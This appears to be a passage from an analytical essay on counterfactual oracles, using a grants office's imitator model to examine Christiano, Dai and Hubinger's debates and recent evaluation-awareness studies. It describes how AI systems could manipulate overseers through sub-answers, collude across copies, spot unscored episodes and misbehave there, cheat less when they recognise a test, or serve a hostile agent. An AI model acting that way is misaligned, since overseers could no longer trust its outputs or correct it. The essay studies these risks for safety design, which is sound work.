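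For example, a clerk has three assistants, each with an unaided share of 0.05, in an office that receives 20,000 applications a year. If the three draws are independent, all three drafts stay hidden in 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125 of episodes, or 0.0125 per cent. If the assistants share one draw, all three drafts stay hidden in 5 per cent of episodes.

| | Independent draws | One shared draw |
|---|---|---|
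| Scored files a year, for each assistant | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Files a year that she handles with no draft at all | 2.5 | 1,000 |
| Share of an assistant's scored files on which she sees another draft | 99.75% | 0% |
| Best forecast for a borderline file, if the other two draft "approve" | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Best forecast for a borderline file, if the other two draft "refuse" | 0.17 | 0.60 |

The forecasts assume that she follows each visible draft half the time. If she sees two "approve" drafts, she ignores both one time in four and then approves with probability 0.6, so her overall probability of approving is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9. Including the few occasions when she sees one draft or none lowers the average to 0.89.

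With independent draws, the assistants can get stuck in either of two states. If all three draft "approve", each learns a forecast of 0.89, which the software's fixed rule turns into another "approve". If all three draft "refuse", perhaps because the office first trained them on a strict year's decisions, each learns 0.17 and keeps drafting "refuse". The counterfactual oracle was supposed to rule out such self-confirming answers, but hiding one draft at a time makes them possible again.

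Christiano was less worried about data of this kind. In the comments on *Contest*, he pointed out that engineers normally collect data in a world that already contains many machine-learning systems, possibly including other versions of the one they are training. They then look for the parameters that best predict the data. He accepted that this process converges to a fixed point, but asked why that was bad. He wanted to avoid powerful optimization working against people.

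The three assistants are harmless by that standard, because each forecasts honestly and none can lower its own loss through its own draft. The applicant has more reason to object, because the drafts together strongly influence the decision. When all three are on the clerk's screen, she approves a borderline file 95 per cent of the time if they read "approve" and 7.5 per cent of the time if they read "refuse".

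A shared draw prevents this without reducing any assistant's training data, but it requires the vendors to cooperate so that every system commits its output before the draw. The office can't include a chatbot on the clerk's phone in the draw, so it also needs a plain rule that she uses no AI on unaided files.

### Sub-questions in an unaided episode

An accurate imitator copies the clerk's mistakes, which is a good reason to break that rule. If she could ask an AI about parts of a complicated budget, she might decide better, and the imitator would learn to predict those better decisions.

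Hubinger proposed this as an entry in *Contest*. His entry builds on Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification, a plan in which a person answers hard questions with help from an AI, the AI learns to predict those answers, and the improved AI then helps her with harder ones. Write M(Q) for the system's answer to question Q, and H(Q | M) for the person's answer if she may consult the system on any question except Q. If the draw hides M(Q), the loss is

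L = d(H(Q | M), M(Q)),

where d is an automatic measure of the distance between two answers. Each sub-question has its own draw. Usually she reads the system's answer. Occasionally the draw hides it, and she answers the sub-question herself, with further sub-questions if she needs them. The software then scores the system on that answer too.

Dai asked whether the system might choose its sub-answers partly to make the main answer easier to predict. Suppose the clerk asks, "Do the quotes support the equipment costs?" If she worked it out herself, she would answer "yes" with probability 0.7. After a "yes" she approves the application with probability 0.6, and after a "no" with probability 0.05. The software shows her "yes" if the system's stated probability is above one half.

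| Stated for the sub-question | She usually reads | Average loss on the application (nats) | Average extra loss on the sub-question (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | "Yes" | 0.676 | 0 |
| 0.49 | "No" | 0.252 | 0.005 |

Stating 0.49 adds 0.09 nats to the loss on the sub-question, but only in the one case in twenty when the software scores it. A system that added the two losses would therefore give the wrong answer, and the applicant would probably lose the grant.

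Christiano replied that each answer is supposed to do well only on its own question. A system with that objective states 0.7, because the loss on the application doesn't count. If its objective were broader, the system would cause trouble even without sub-questions, since it could answer one question in a way that made the next one easier.

Dai accepted much of this but still distinguished nested questions from questions asked in sequence. Suppose each file arrives with the full history of earlier drafts, and the imitator's goal is to forecast well on any given file and history. Manipulating the clerk on Monday's file changes which history accompanies Tuesday's, but it doesn't make any particular file with its history easier to forecast. A misleading sub-answer can make a file easier to forecast, because it changes the clerk's decision on the same file that the software is scoring. Dai then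 noticed a flaw in this argument, which is that an oracle that escaped its confinement could supply a false history.

Dai also worried about "simulation warfare". Roughly, a higher-level system might simulate a lower-level one, which would then have a reason to cooperate in case it was in one of the simulations. This is speculation about systems far more capable than anything an office would use to forecast approvals.

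### Hubinger's repairs and their price

Hubinger first suggested giving a reward only if the draw also hides the system's answer to every sub-question. Nothing the system writes can then reach the person in a scored episode. He acknowledged that such rewards would be very rare, so the scheme would work only if engineers could specify the system's objective directly instead of training it on many examples. He thought any counterfactual oracle needed that strong assumption anyway.

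Dai objected that people would have to answer the whole tree of questions by hand. With three sub-questions per question and five levels below the first, the tree contains

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 questions.

At ten minutes per question, the clerk would spend about 61 hours on one application. Under Hubinger's original scheme, with independent draws and ε at 0.05, she would answer an average of only 1.18 questions per scored application. The system would answer nearly all the others, and its answers are the ones that could mislead her.

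If the draws were independent, the chance of hiding all 363 sub-answers in the tree would be about 1 in 10⁴⁷². A single draw for the whole tree, like the one the three assistants could share, would solve that problem, but she would still have the 61 hours.

Hubinger also proposed two approximations. One makes an erasure more likely with each further sub-question. But even if the draw hid each sub-answer 99 times in 100, it would hide all 363 less than 3 per cent of the time. The other increases the reward exponentially with depth, so that most of the expected reward comes from complete erasures. In the easiest case, a single chain of five sub-questions, each with an unaided share of 0.05, complete erasure happens once in 3.2 million scored applications. For complete erasures to provide just over half the expected reward, the reward would have to grow about fortyfold at each level, to roughly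 100 million times the ordinary amount. No office could train a system on such large and rare rewards.

Dai doubted that complete erasure was worth approximating, because people in the unaided world would run out of resources before they finished the tree, and the oracle would have nothing useful to predict. He preferred to have the oracle predict what people would write down if they thought about the question for a while. For the clerk, that would mean an hour alone with the file, which gives her more time but no access to knowledge she lacks.

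Hubinger agreed that Dai had a point and turned to another possibility. If each answer served only its own question, the original scheme might be safe. But copies of the system might still cooperate without communicating, because each could expect the others to reason as it did. They could all make the person easier to predict and all benefit. To prevent this, he proposed a zero-sum loss:

loss on Q = distance on Q − average distance on the other hidden questions in the tree.

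These losses add up to zero across the tree, so the copies can't all gain at once. He was unsure that this would work, because the sum includes only questions whose answers the draw hid. In the equipment-quotes example, the misleading "no" can influence the clerk only if she reads it, and then the software doesn't score it, so the loss that should offset the gain on the application is missing from the sum. The subtracted term also wouldn't change gradient descent's updates.

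Liam Donovan asked whether using a different oracle for every sub-question would help. Hubinger answered that it depends on each oracle's objective. One oracle's objective might count its copies' rewards as much as its own, while another's might count only its own. Engineers could hardly tell the two apart by testing them on ordinary training questions.

A different commenter on *Contest* described another danger of free-text answers. The system could answer any query with a convincing argument that the reader should return that same argument. A person who read it as the answer to a sub-question would then repeat it as her answer to the question above, and the system's prediction would match perfectly. Only the questions at the bottom of the tree, where she has no sub-answers to read, would be unaffected. If the office limits sub-answers to "yes" and "no", the system cannot give her an argument,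 though it can still mislead her with the wrong answer.

### When somebody else enters the decision

The comparator treats each database entry as the clerk's decision, whether or not she made it. Suppose a sham charity regularly sends the office applications, of which she would approve one in ten. An accomplice who has her password replaces a random half of her unaided decisions on them with approvals. The recorded approval rate rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the imitator learns to output 0.55. The fixed rule then drafts "approve" for every such application, and because she follows half of the drafts, she approves 55 per cent of the assisted ones as well.

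By altering one file in forty, the accomplice has raised the approval rate on nearly all the others from 10 to 55 per cent. The imitator had no part in the fraud and forecast the records accurately. Each unaided decision stands in for about nineteen assisted ones, so the office should protect the records of unaided decisions more carefully than the rest, for example by regularly asking the clerk to confirm a sample.

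In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) describe the general problem by comparing a predictor's source of data to a camera. A system that predicts what a camera will show makes the same prediction whether a diamond stays in its vault or a thief steals it and puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the lens. A language model's camera is the whole process that collects its training text. They warn that such a model may predict the output of other AI systems without its users knowing. The same problem applies to the clerk's account, because if she copies her answers from a chatbot, the office has an imitation of the chatbot.

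Hubinger and colleagues mainly propose choosing the model's context carefully, so that it predicts people rather than hostile AIs. But they point out that users can specify only observations, not the facts behind them. Adding "the clerk decided this herself" to the imitator's input would help only as long as nobody attached that label to decisions she hadn't made herself.

Missing records can also mislead the imitator. In *Contest*, Dai suggested asking an oracle to predict crimes or disasters, but warned that it couldn't predict any that disabled the oracle or its feedback, so its users might feel safe for the wrong reason. Similarly, the clerk might pass her most suspicious unaided files to a fraud team that never enters a decision in the database. The comparator can't score those files, so the imitator learns only from the suspicious applications she judged herself, and probably overestimates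 how often she would approve the rest.

### Messages from a future AI

Oracle researchers have discussed stranger versions, in which whoever writes the answer doesn't exist yet. A contestant called cousin_it suggested that if an oracle stays silent, its user should wait a week and then write the most useful possible message to her past self, which is the message the oracle predicts. Each message could draw on an oracle's prediction of the next, so a chain of 52 weekly messages would carry information back a year.

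But cousin_it then argued against using the idea. If a hostile AI took power in the world where the oracle stays silent, it could write the message itself. An accurate oracle would deliver that message to people in the present, who might follow its instructions and create the hostile AI sooner. Any oracle with long answers would have this risk, and a chain of such oracles could pass a message back from decades ahead. Chris Leong raised the same worry about Dai's plan to predict forum posts, since an AI might have written some of them to manipulate readers. Dai suggested predicting a more secure forum, such as a research team's internal forum.

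The scenario depends on several uncertain steps. Dai pointed out that the hostile AI would have to spend resources in its own world to benefit itself in a different one, where people do read the oracle's answer. Counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in decision theory, is about whether an agent should make that kind of sacrifice. Dai also thought cousin_it was too categorical in concluding that nobody should use such oracles, because they might still be the best option in some circumstances. cousin_it agreed on both points.

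At first, cousin_it considered allowing only short-range oracles whose periods never overlap. That would require worldwide coordination, and people would be tempted to bend the rule. The discussion in *Contest* produced a less restrictive remedy. Whenever an erasure hides the answer of an oracle that looks N days ahead, people would stop using oracles for N days. Whoever writes the message would then have no oracle to consult, and the chain would break. "Erasure insurance" would compensate clients for the interruption.

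This remedy causes little disruption only if erasures are rare. With an unaided share of 0.05, a person who consulted a seven-day oracle every day would have to go without it roughly a quarter of the time. The remedy also doesn't stop a hostile AI that arises within the N days, because its message has to jump back only once.

Breaking the chain amounts to extending Armstrong and O'Rourke's ban on a second oracle to cover a period of time. For the clerk, that period is the few minutes she spends on a file, and a one-word draft has almost no room for a message.

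Dai lists two related problems in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, and notes that neither is specific to counterfactual oracles. In "reward takeover", the oracle predicts that a hostile agent, such as an unaligned AI or an unfriendly government, will gain control of its training data or reward, so it outputs something that benefits that agent at the user's expense. The accomplice with the clerk's password is a small-scale example, except that the accomplice has to alter real records first, while reward takeover requires only that the oracle expect somebody to alter them. The risk should grow with the delay between a forecast and its scoring, which is short for the clerk.

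"Benign induction" is the more speculative of the two. The oracle might assign a high probability to the hypothesis that our world is a simulation, or a kind of zoo, whose alien operators will change the oracle's training signal at some specific moment. This hypothesis fits all the past data as well as the ordinary hypothesis that the clerk will keep deciding, so no test on past files can distinguish them. When the moment arrives, the oracle would output whatever it predicts the operators will reward, which might help them take over.

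Nobody has observed anything like this. An imitator that outputs one probability per file could do little harm through it, because a single wrong draft would affect one application, and the next scored episode would count against the belief that produced it. An oracle that wrote research plans or code would be more dangerous, because its users might act on one bad answer before any scored episode exposed the mistake.

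## How far unaided episodes resemble assisted ones

With an unaided share of 0.05, the office scores one file in twenty and uses the imitator's drafts on the other nineteen. The score is useful only if the imitator behaves the same way on all twenty. Christiano gives a reason to expect this in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. If the software randomly selects the files to score after the imitator has committed its output, and the imitator can't predict the selection, then the files it trains on can't differ noticeably from the rest. He concludes that a learner that behaves well in training must also behave well in use.

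### What the guarantee covers

Write x for everything the imitator receives before it commits its output, including the application, the date and any notes on the file. The draw comes later and picks every file with the same probability, so

P(x | unaided) = P(x | assisted).

The imitator's output, a, depends only on x and perhaps on some randomness inside the imitator. The file and the output together therefore also have the same distribution in both kinds of episode:

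P(x, a | unaided) = P(x, a | assisted).

Anything an engineer can check from the file and the imitator's output happens equally often in unaided and assisted episodes. For example, if the imitator gives approval a probability above 0.9 on 12 per cent of unaided files, it does so on about 12 per cent of assisted ones.

An archive of old decisions offers no such assurance. Suppose one weak institute sent in all of last year's marine proposals. An imitator trained on that archive might learn to predict a refusal whenever an application mentions the sea, and keep doing so after better institutes began to apply. Christiano lists misleading correlations like this one, along with gradual change in the data, among the well-known problems of supervised learning. Drawing the training files at random from live work helps with both, because the new institutes' proposals then appear among the scored files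 in their true proportion.

The correction takes time, though. When the office opens a new funding scheme, the imitator drafts decisions on an average of nineteen applications to that scheme before the software scores one.

The guarantee also applies only to how often mistakes happen, so any single file could still contain one. If 1,000 scored files contain no serious mistakes, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 0.3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). At that rate, 57 of the year's 19,000 assisted files would contain one.

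The equations cover only the moment when the imitator commits its output, not what the clerk does next or what happens to the file afterwards.

### Cues that give away the draw

If the software makes the draw before it passes the file to the imitator, the result can leak to the imitator. Unaided files might arrive after a longer delay or carry an extra line in the template. The office might schedule all unaided work for Tuesdays, when a supervisor is in. The Polish colonoscopy centres switched their AI system on and off by date, and an imitator could easily learn which dates were unaided.

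Write π(x) for the probability that an episode is unaided, given what the imitator can see. Its expected loss on that file is

π(x) · [−p₀ ln q − (1 − p₀) ln(1 − q)].

The best q is p₀ whenever π(x) is above zero. A weak cue that lowers π(x) from 0.05 to 0.01 only cuts the imitator's training on such files to a fifth. But if π(x) is zero, every output has an expected loss of zero, so the scoring rule doesn't constrain what the imitator writes.

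An output that training doesn't constrain can still be good. An imitator scored only on Tuesdays would probably behave the same way on other days, since its training gives it no reason to do otherwise. The danger is greater if training has left the imitator with some other aim. Suppose a misleading output gains it b in an assisted episode and loses it c in an unaided one. If π is the probability that an episode is unaided, misleading has a positive expected payoff whenever b(1 − π) > cπ. At π = 0.05, b must exceed c/19, but at π = 0.001 it need only exceed c/999.

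An office can also create a perfect cue by accident. If managers keep urgent applications out of the unaided episodes because the clerk is slower without drafts, the software never scores an urgent application. The imitator can then use the word "urgent" on a file to identify an episode that won't be scored.

Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, gives some idea of how well current systems pick up cues. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve language models whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues treat these figures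 as an upper bound, because a model that can answer the question when asked might never consider it unprompted.

However, Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of six models whose written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of safety-test runs, depending on the model, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of similar real coding sessions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier reading models' internal activity could also separate test prompts from real ones, with a score above 0.7 in all six models it examined.

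Recognising a test can change what a model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) took a task on which models tend to cheat and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark. The cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, but only from 57 to 53 per cent for its predecessor. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it shows that one line might be enough to change a model's behaviour. Another user, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, where awareness of the test shaped a choice in 43 per cent of transcripts. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't report which way the behaviour changed, or by how much.

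In the OpenAI study, all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Their interpretation of the test seems to have affected the results. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. The tests were matched only approximately to real sessions. Still, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores also tended to behave better in production, so the test was of some use for comparing them.

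In all of these tests, evaluators invent scenarios and simulate tools, and a model can notice the flaws. The selection draw differs because every file in the grants office is a real application, and the software decides whether to score the imitator's output only after the imitator has committed it, so there is nothing for even a perfect detector to find. The most similar test design takes its contexts from real use, which does seem to close the gap. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that models recognised the simulation about as often as they suspected real production use of being a test.

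The evidence therefore applies mainly to offices that depart from the design, for example by scoring the imitator on specially written files. Departures may also become riskier as imitators improve. OpenAI has found that models' reasoning about how people grade or oversee them increased during some training meant to improve capabilities.

An office can check its own software for cues. Engineers could train a classifier on last year's files to guess, from what the imitator receives, which ones the draw picked, then test it on this year's 1,000 unaided and 19,000 assisted files. If there is no cue, its score should fall within about 0.02 of 0.5, the level expected from chance, 95% of the time. A higher score would indicate a leak, but even if the score is normal, a more capable system might find a cue that the classifier missed.

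### A clerk who knows she is alone

Even if the draw is perfectly hidden, the clerk can tell its result because there is no draft on her screen. People often behave differently when they know they are being recorded, which researchers call an observer effect. The imitator then learns how she decides when she knows her decision will be scored against a machine's.

For example, she may take more care when she sees the blank space. Suppose that on an ordinary day she would approve 60 per cent of borderline applications. When the space is blank, she also checks the budget line by line, finds a serious fault in a quarter of the applications, and refuses those, so her unaided approval rate drops to 45 per cent. If the imitator can't detect the faults, it learns to predict 0.45 for every borderline application, and the software's fixed rule turns that into a "refuse" draft. In assisted episodes,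 where she works at her ordinary pace and follows half the drafts, she approves only 30 per cent. If she had taken only her usual care when unaided, the drafts would have read "approve" and she would have approved 80 per cent in assisted episodes.

If the imitator can detect the faults, her extra care becomes an advantage. The imitator learns to assign 0.6 to sound budgets and almost zero to faulty ones, and she can learn from its drafts about problems she would have missed at her ordinary pace.

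Christiano relies on this advantage when he lets the overseer think for longer. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, he proposes testing it by recording the circumstances of some decisions, having people deliberate on them at length, and seeing whether an AI or a human better predicts their conclusions. The office could pick a few hundred files, have the clerk spend an hour on each, and compare her conclusions with the imitator's sealed drafts and with her own ten-minute decisions on the same files. She would have to make the quick decisions first, long enough before to have forgotten them. Christiano thinks the objection to automating such decisions would be substantially weaker if the drafts matched her considered judgement more often than her quick decisions did.

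She might also decide strategically, because each of her unaided decisions helps determine the drafts for about nineteen other files. If she thinks the office is too generous, she could refuse every doubtful application she handles alone so that the drafts for the rest follow the same policy. The imitator would forecast her unaided decisions accurately, but they would no longer reflect her honest view of each application.

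Medical researchers deal with observer effects by blinding, which means keeping participants from knowing which treatment they received, often by giving the untreated group a dummy pill. The equivalent here would be a dummy draft, chosen by coin toss and shown in every unaided episode. The draft wouldn't depend on the imitator's output, so it would satisfy the condition for an uninfluenced decision. But she would follow half the dummy drafts. If she would approve an application 99 times in 100 on her own, she would approve it only about 74 times in 100 with the dummy drafts. This would be unfair to the applicant and would train the imitator to predict mistakes caused by the coin.

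A better method is to have her record a provisional decision on every file before she learns whether a draft will appear, so that she can't take more care over the unaided ones. But she then has to do the full work on every file, which loses most of the time the drafts were supposed to save.

If the office sends out the imitator's decisions without showing them to the clerk, every file she sees is unaided, so she can't notice a contrast with assisted ones. Christiano's rarely consulted overseer works this way. The clerk may still be more careful than one in an office without AI, because she knows the system will extend her few decisions to many other files.

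One of Dai's entries in *Contest* blinds the judges instead. An oracle picks the most overlooked comment on a forum, and judges rate it alongside a few random comments without knowing which is which. An office could review its clerk the same way, by having a colleague read an unlabeled mixture of her assisted and unaided decisions and rate how thoroughly she had examined each file. This would measure the observer effect without removing it.

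### Files that take several steps

So far each file has needed only one decision. But a large grant might take twenty steps, in which the clerk checks eligibility, sends the applicant questions, reads the replies and negotiates the budget. Suppose one draw decides whether the whole file is unaided or assisted. In an unaided file the clerk takes every step herself, and the comparator scores the imitator's sealed output for each step. In an assisted file the office carries out the imitator's steps.

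Christiano's guarantee holds at step one. At step two, the assisted file already contains something the imitator did. If the imitator sent the applicant a question that the clerk would never have asked, the reply leads to a situation that no unaided file contains and that the imitator wasn't trained to handle. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes the file even further from the files it was trained on. Imitation learning researchers call this compounding error.

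Suppose the imitator chooses the wrong step 1 per cent of the time in situations that the clerk's own work produces. In the worst case, every step after its first mistake is also wrong. The expected number of wrong steps in a file with T steps is then

Σ [1 − 0.99ᵗ], summed from t = 1 to T.

| Steps in the file | Files with at least one mistake | Expected wrong steps, if mistakes don't spread | Expected wrong steps, if every later step is also wrong |
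|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.20 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1.00 | 37.2 |

As long as mistakes are rare, the worst-case number of them grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A real imitator would often recover. If it were wrong only 20 per cent of the time after its first mistake, a twenty-step file would have 0.54 wrong steps on average, still nearly three times as many as if mistakes didn't spread.

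The imitation loss wouldn't show any of this. The clerk takes every step in unaided files, so the imitator is scored only in situations she produced, and its measured error rate stays at 1 per cent however long the files are.

A long file may also reveal to the imitator whether it is being scored. By step two it can read the letter sent at step one, and it may be able to tell whether it or the clerk wrote that letter. If it recognised the letter as its own, it would know that the rest of the file wasn't being scored. Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of trace is hard to remove. The identity of the AI model that wrote a real-use transcript explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in how test-like other models judged the transcript to be, and the effect remained when a different model rewrote up to the last nine messages. These experiments compared AI models with one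 another, not with people.

Old files can't show how applicants would have answered the imitator's questions, because they contain only replies to the clerk's. OpenAI has the same difficulty when it replays recorded sessions with software agents. If an agent does something that isn't in the recording, a separate language model makes up the tool's response. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in these responses can reveal that the environment is artificial. A grants office that used a chatbot to play the applicants would have the same problem.

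Another remedy is to make a new random draw at every step, as in Christiano's original proposal, where the system flips a coin each time it is about to act. In a twenty-step file with ε at 0.05, the clerk would take one step on average, usually after the imitator had taken several. The software would then score the imitator in the situations its own work produces, and the guarantee would hold again at each step.

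With a draw for each step, she reads the imitator's earlier work before she makes a scored decision, so a leading question at step one could make her decision at step five easier to predict. The office therefore has to choose between a draw for each file, which keeps the imitator's output away from her, and a draw for each step, which tests the imitator where it will work. Safety under the second option depends on the imitator minimizing only the loss at the current step, much as carry-over is harmless to the incentives only if the imitator ignores later episodes.

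### What an unaided prediction is good for

A counterfactual oracle's answer is, as Armstrong put it in *Contest*, "about another world, that we don't inhabit", which makes it misleading for some purposes. If a manager used the imitator's forecasts to plan next year's budget, and it gave each of 10,000 borderline applications a 0.6 chance of approval, she would expect 6,000 approvals. But the clerk will see an "approve" draft on 95 per cent of them and approve those at a rate of 0.8. With the rest still approved at 0.6, the office should expect 7,900 approvals. The budget would be short by 1,900 grants even though every forecast was right about the clerk working alone.

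A forecast of 0.6 also means only that the clerk would probably approve the project. It isn't a recommendation to fund the project.

Dai's proposal to predict the best posts on a research forum is a case where the user still needs an unaided prediction. Once people read the predicted posts, they will write something different, so the prediction won't come true. That hardly matters, because a sound argument in one of the posts is still sound when read early. It is enough that readers get the posts sooner and can check the arguments themselves, even if the posts aren't the best possible research.

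The proposal needs good predictions because a system that makes approximate ones might have non-human values. Dai calls this worry "safe approximation" in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. Christiano was less concerned. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, he wrote that a system with a weak predictor might make errors that a human overseer would catch, but that differences between its preferences and the overseer's wouldn't cause it to fail.

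The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart in practice, and the loss doesn't distinguish them. Suppose one application in a thousand involves dangerous research, which the clerk would approve only 2 per cent of the time. One imitator predicts these correctly but gives a 0.63 probability of approval instead of 0.60 on borderline applications, which make up half of all files. Another is perfect on everything else but gives 0.6 for the dangerous projects, as if the clerk had no particular concern about danger.

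| | Slightly wrong on borderline files | Badly wrong on dangerous ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average extra loss per file (nats) | 0.00096 | 0.00081 |
| Drafts that its errors change | None | "Approve" on every dangerous project |
| Clerk's approval rate for dangerous projects, if she follows half the "approve" drafts | At most 2% | 51% |

The imitator that ignores danger has the better score. In an office with 20,000 applications a year, it would lead the clerk to approve about ten dangerous projects, when she would probably have approved none on her own. The software would score its forecast for a dangerous project about once a year.

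## The cost in data and in withheld help

Over T episodes, the selection draw leaves about εT unaided. Each of these gives the imitator one label, which is a correct answer to learn from. With 20,000 applications a year and an unaided share of ε = 0.05, the office gets 1,000 labels a year. To produce them, the clerk works through 1,000 files without a draft, which takes her about 167 hours at ten minutes each.

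At Christiano's example rate of 0.001 per cent, ten million decisions would yield only 100 labels. Labels for rare cases are scarcer still. If one application in 1,000 involves dangerous research and the unaided share is 1 per cent, the imitator gets one label for such projects in every 100,000 applications. By the time it has ten such labels, the office will have used its drafts on about 990 dangerous projects. Some real tasks involve cases this rare, such as fraud, which occurs in about one payment in 1,000 according to *How we built it*, the payments company Stripe's account of its fraud detection.

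### The best number of unaided episodes

More labels improve the forecasts but leave the clerk without help more often. Suppose each unaided episode costs c, and after n labels the imitator's excess loss (its loss above the best attainable) is a/n per assisted episode. The total cost over T episodes is then

nc + Ta/n.

The derivative with respect to n is c − Ta/n², which is zero when

n = √(aT/c).

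The a/n rule comes from ordinary sampling error. An imitator that estimates a single approval rate from m labels has an average excess loss of about 1/(2m) nats. With eight equally common kinds of application, each gets n/8 labels, so the average excess is 8/(2n), or 4/n, and a is 4. If c is 1, going without a draft is as bad as one nat of excess loss. Over a million episodes, the best n is then 2,000, an unaided share of 0.2 per cent.

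| Unaided episodes | Unaided share | Cost of withheld help | Cost of excess loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 500 | 8,000 | 8,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 4,000 | 0.4% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 50,000 | 5% | 50,000 | 80 | 50,080 |

Having 1,000 too few labels adds 1,000 to the total, while having 1,000 too many adds only 333, so an office that is unsure of its figures should choose a larger n. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives hospitals the same advice about medical risk scores.

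The best n grows only with the square root of T, so a small office needs to handle a larger share of its files unaided than a big one. For 20,000 applications, the formula gives 283 unaided files, or 1.4 per cent, at a total cost of 566. With the 1,000 files in the running example, the total would be 1,080. Christiano's 0.001 per cent would be the best share for 40 billion decisions, which a thousand machines, each making a million decisions a day, would reach in 40 days.

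### Labels that arrive late or go out of date

The formula assumes that the office gathers all its labels before it shows the clerk any drafts. This order uses the labels most efficiently, because every assisted episode benefits from all of them. The clerk's scored decisions are also free of carry-over from the drafts. But the imitator could then infer from a file's date that scoring had ended, and the first few months' files may differ from later ones, so Christiano's guarantee no longer holds.

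A constant unaided share avoids both problems but makes the early drafts worse. After t episodes the imitator has only εt labels, and its excess loss adds up to about (a/ε) ln(εT) over the whole period. A compromise is to start with a high share and let it fall. If the share at episode t is k/√t, the total cost is

2kc√T + a√T/k,

which is lowest when k = √(a/2c), or 1.41 in the example. The clerk then handles about 14 per cent of files alone after the first hundred, 1.4 per cent after ten thousand and 0.14 per cent after a million.

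| When the unaided episodes come | Cost of withheld help | Cost of excess loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| At a falling share | 2,830 | 2,830 | 5,660 |
| At the best constant share, 0.55% | 5,500 | 6,260 | 11,760 |

The falling share costs about 40 per cent more than the cheapest schedule, and it never reaches zero.

The formula also holds only if the clerk's habits and her files stay the same. At 20,000 applications a year, a million episodes take 50 years, and by the last year nobody would trust labels from the first. If labels were no longer usable after a year, the office would need 283 new ones each year, or about 14,000 over the 50 years.

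Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues work out how many people to hold out when the thing being predicted keeps drifting. For a population of N people, their best strategy updates the score about N^(1/3) times in a given period and holds out about N^(1/3) people for each update, so the total held out grows as N^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 people in a population of a million, compared with 1,000 without drift.

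Sometimes conditions are stable enough for a model to stay accurate for years without retraining. Scotland's health service used one version of SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions, from 2013 to 2023 without updating the model. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* tested that version's successor by training a model once, on data up to May 2014, and tracking its accuracy until May 2017. It found no significant decline, although the health service still had to recalculate each patient's score as the patient's health changed.

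A small ε matters less than it seems to, because although the formula counts excess loss on all T episodes when only T − n are assisted, the correction is a constant, a, and doesn't change the best n. A problem can arise when n is a large part of the workload. For an imitator with a thousand separate approval rates to learn, a would be 500 and the best n for one year would be about 3,160 files, or 16 per cent. The clerk might fall behind with that many, and each further unaided file would then cost more than the last.

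### What the remedies for leaks add

Fresh labels help the imitator keep up with a clerk who is changing, but they don't show how she would decide if she had never seen a draft. To get closer to that, the office could give her a recovery period of w unaided episodes before each scored one, in the hope that the effect of earlier drafts wears off. Each label then requires w + 1 unaided episodes.

With w at 24, keeping the 2,000 labels would mean 50,000 episodes without help. Accepting fewer labels gives a lower total. Replacing c with 25c in the formula gives n = 400, which means 10,000 episodes without help and an excess loss of another 10,000, for a total of 20,000, five times the original 4,000. In general, a recovery period multiplies the lowest possible total by √(w + 1).

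Nobody knows how long a recovery period should be, and the Norwegian colonoscopy trial didn't measure how quickly any loss of skill faded. If the clerk needed a week to recover, she would have to handle about 385 files unaided before the office could score one. At ten minutes each, those files would take her 64 hours, so the office would also have to hire somebody or let a backlog build up.

Scoring several files after each recovery period reduces the amount of help withheld per label. With 24 recovery files followed by 24 scored ones, she works without help on only two files per label. But her mood and whatever she has just read can affect all her decisions in an afternoon, so 24 of them carry less information than 24 spread through the year. Payment companies have a similar problem. In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Michael Manapat pointed out that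 a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row. A company that wants independent observations therefore has to let through or block the whole session, so it risks ten payments to learn about one customer.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may learn how a risk score behaves and apply what they learn to patients without one. They don't consider this serious, because a lasting change in how doctors work counts as drift, and the next held-out group will reflect it. That is reasonable for a hospital, which wants to know the risk under current practice, but the grants office wants the judgement the clerk had before the drafts changed it.

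They also suggest dividing the staff, so that some doctors see only held-out patients. An office could likewise employ a second clerk who never sees a draft. Her decisions would need no recovery period because they would have no carry-over, but the imitator would then learn to imitate her instead of her colleague.

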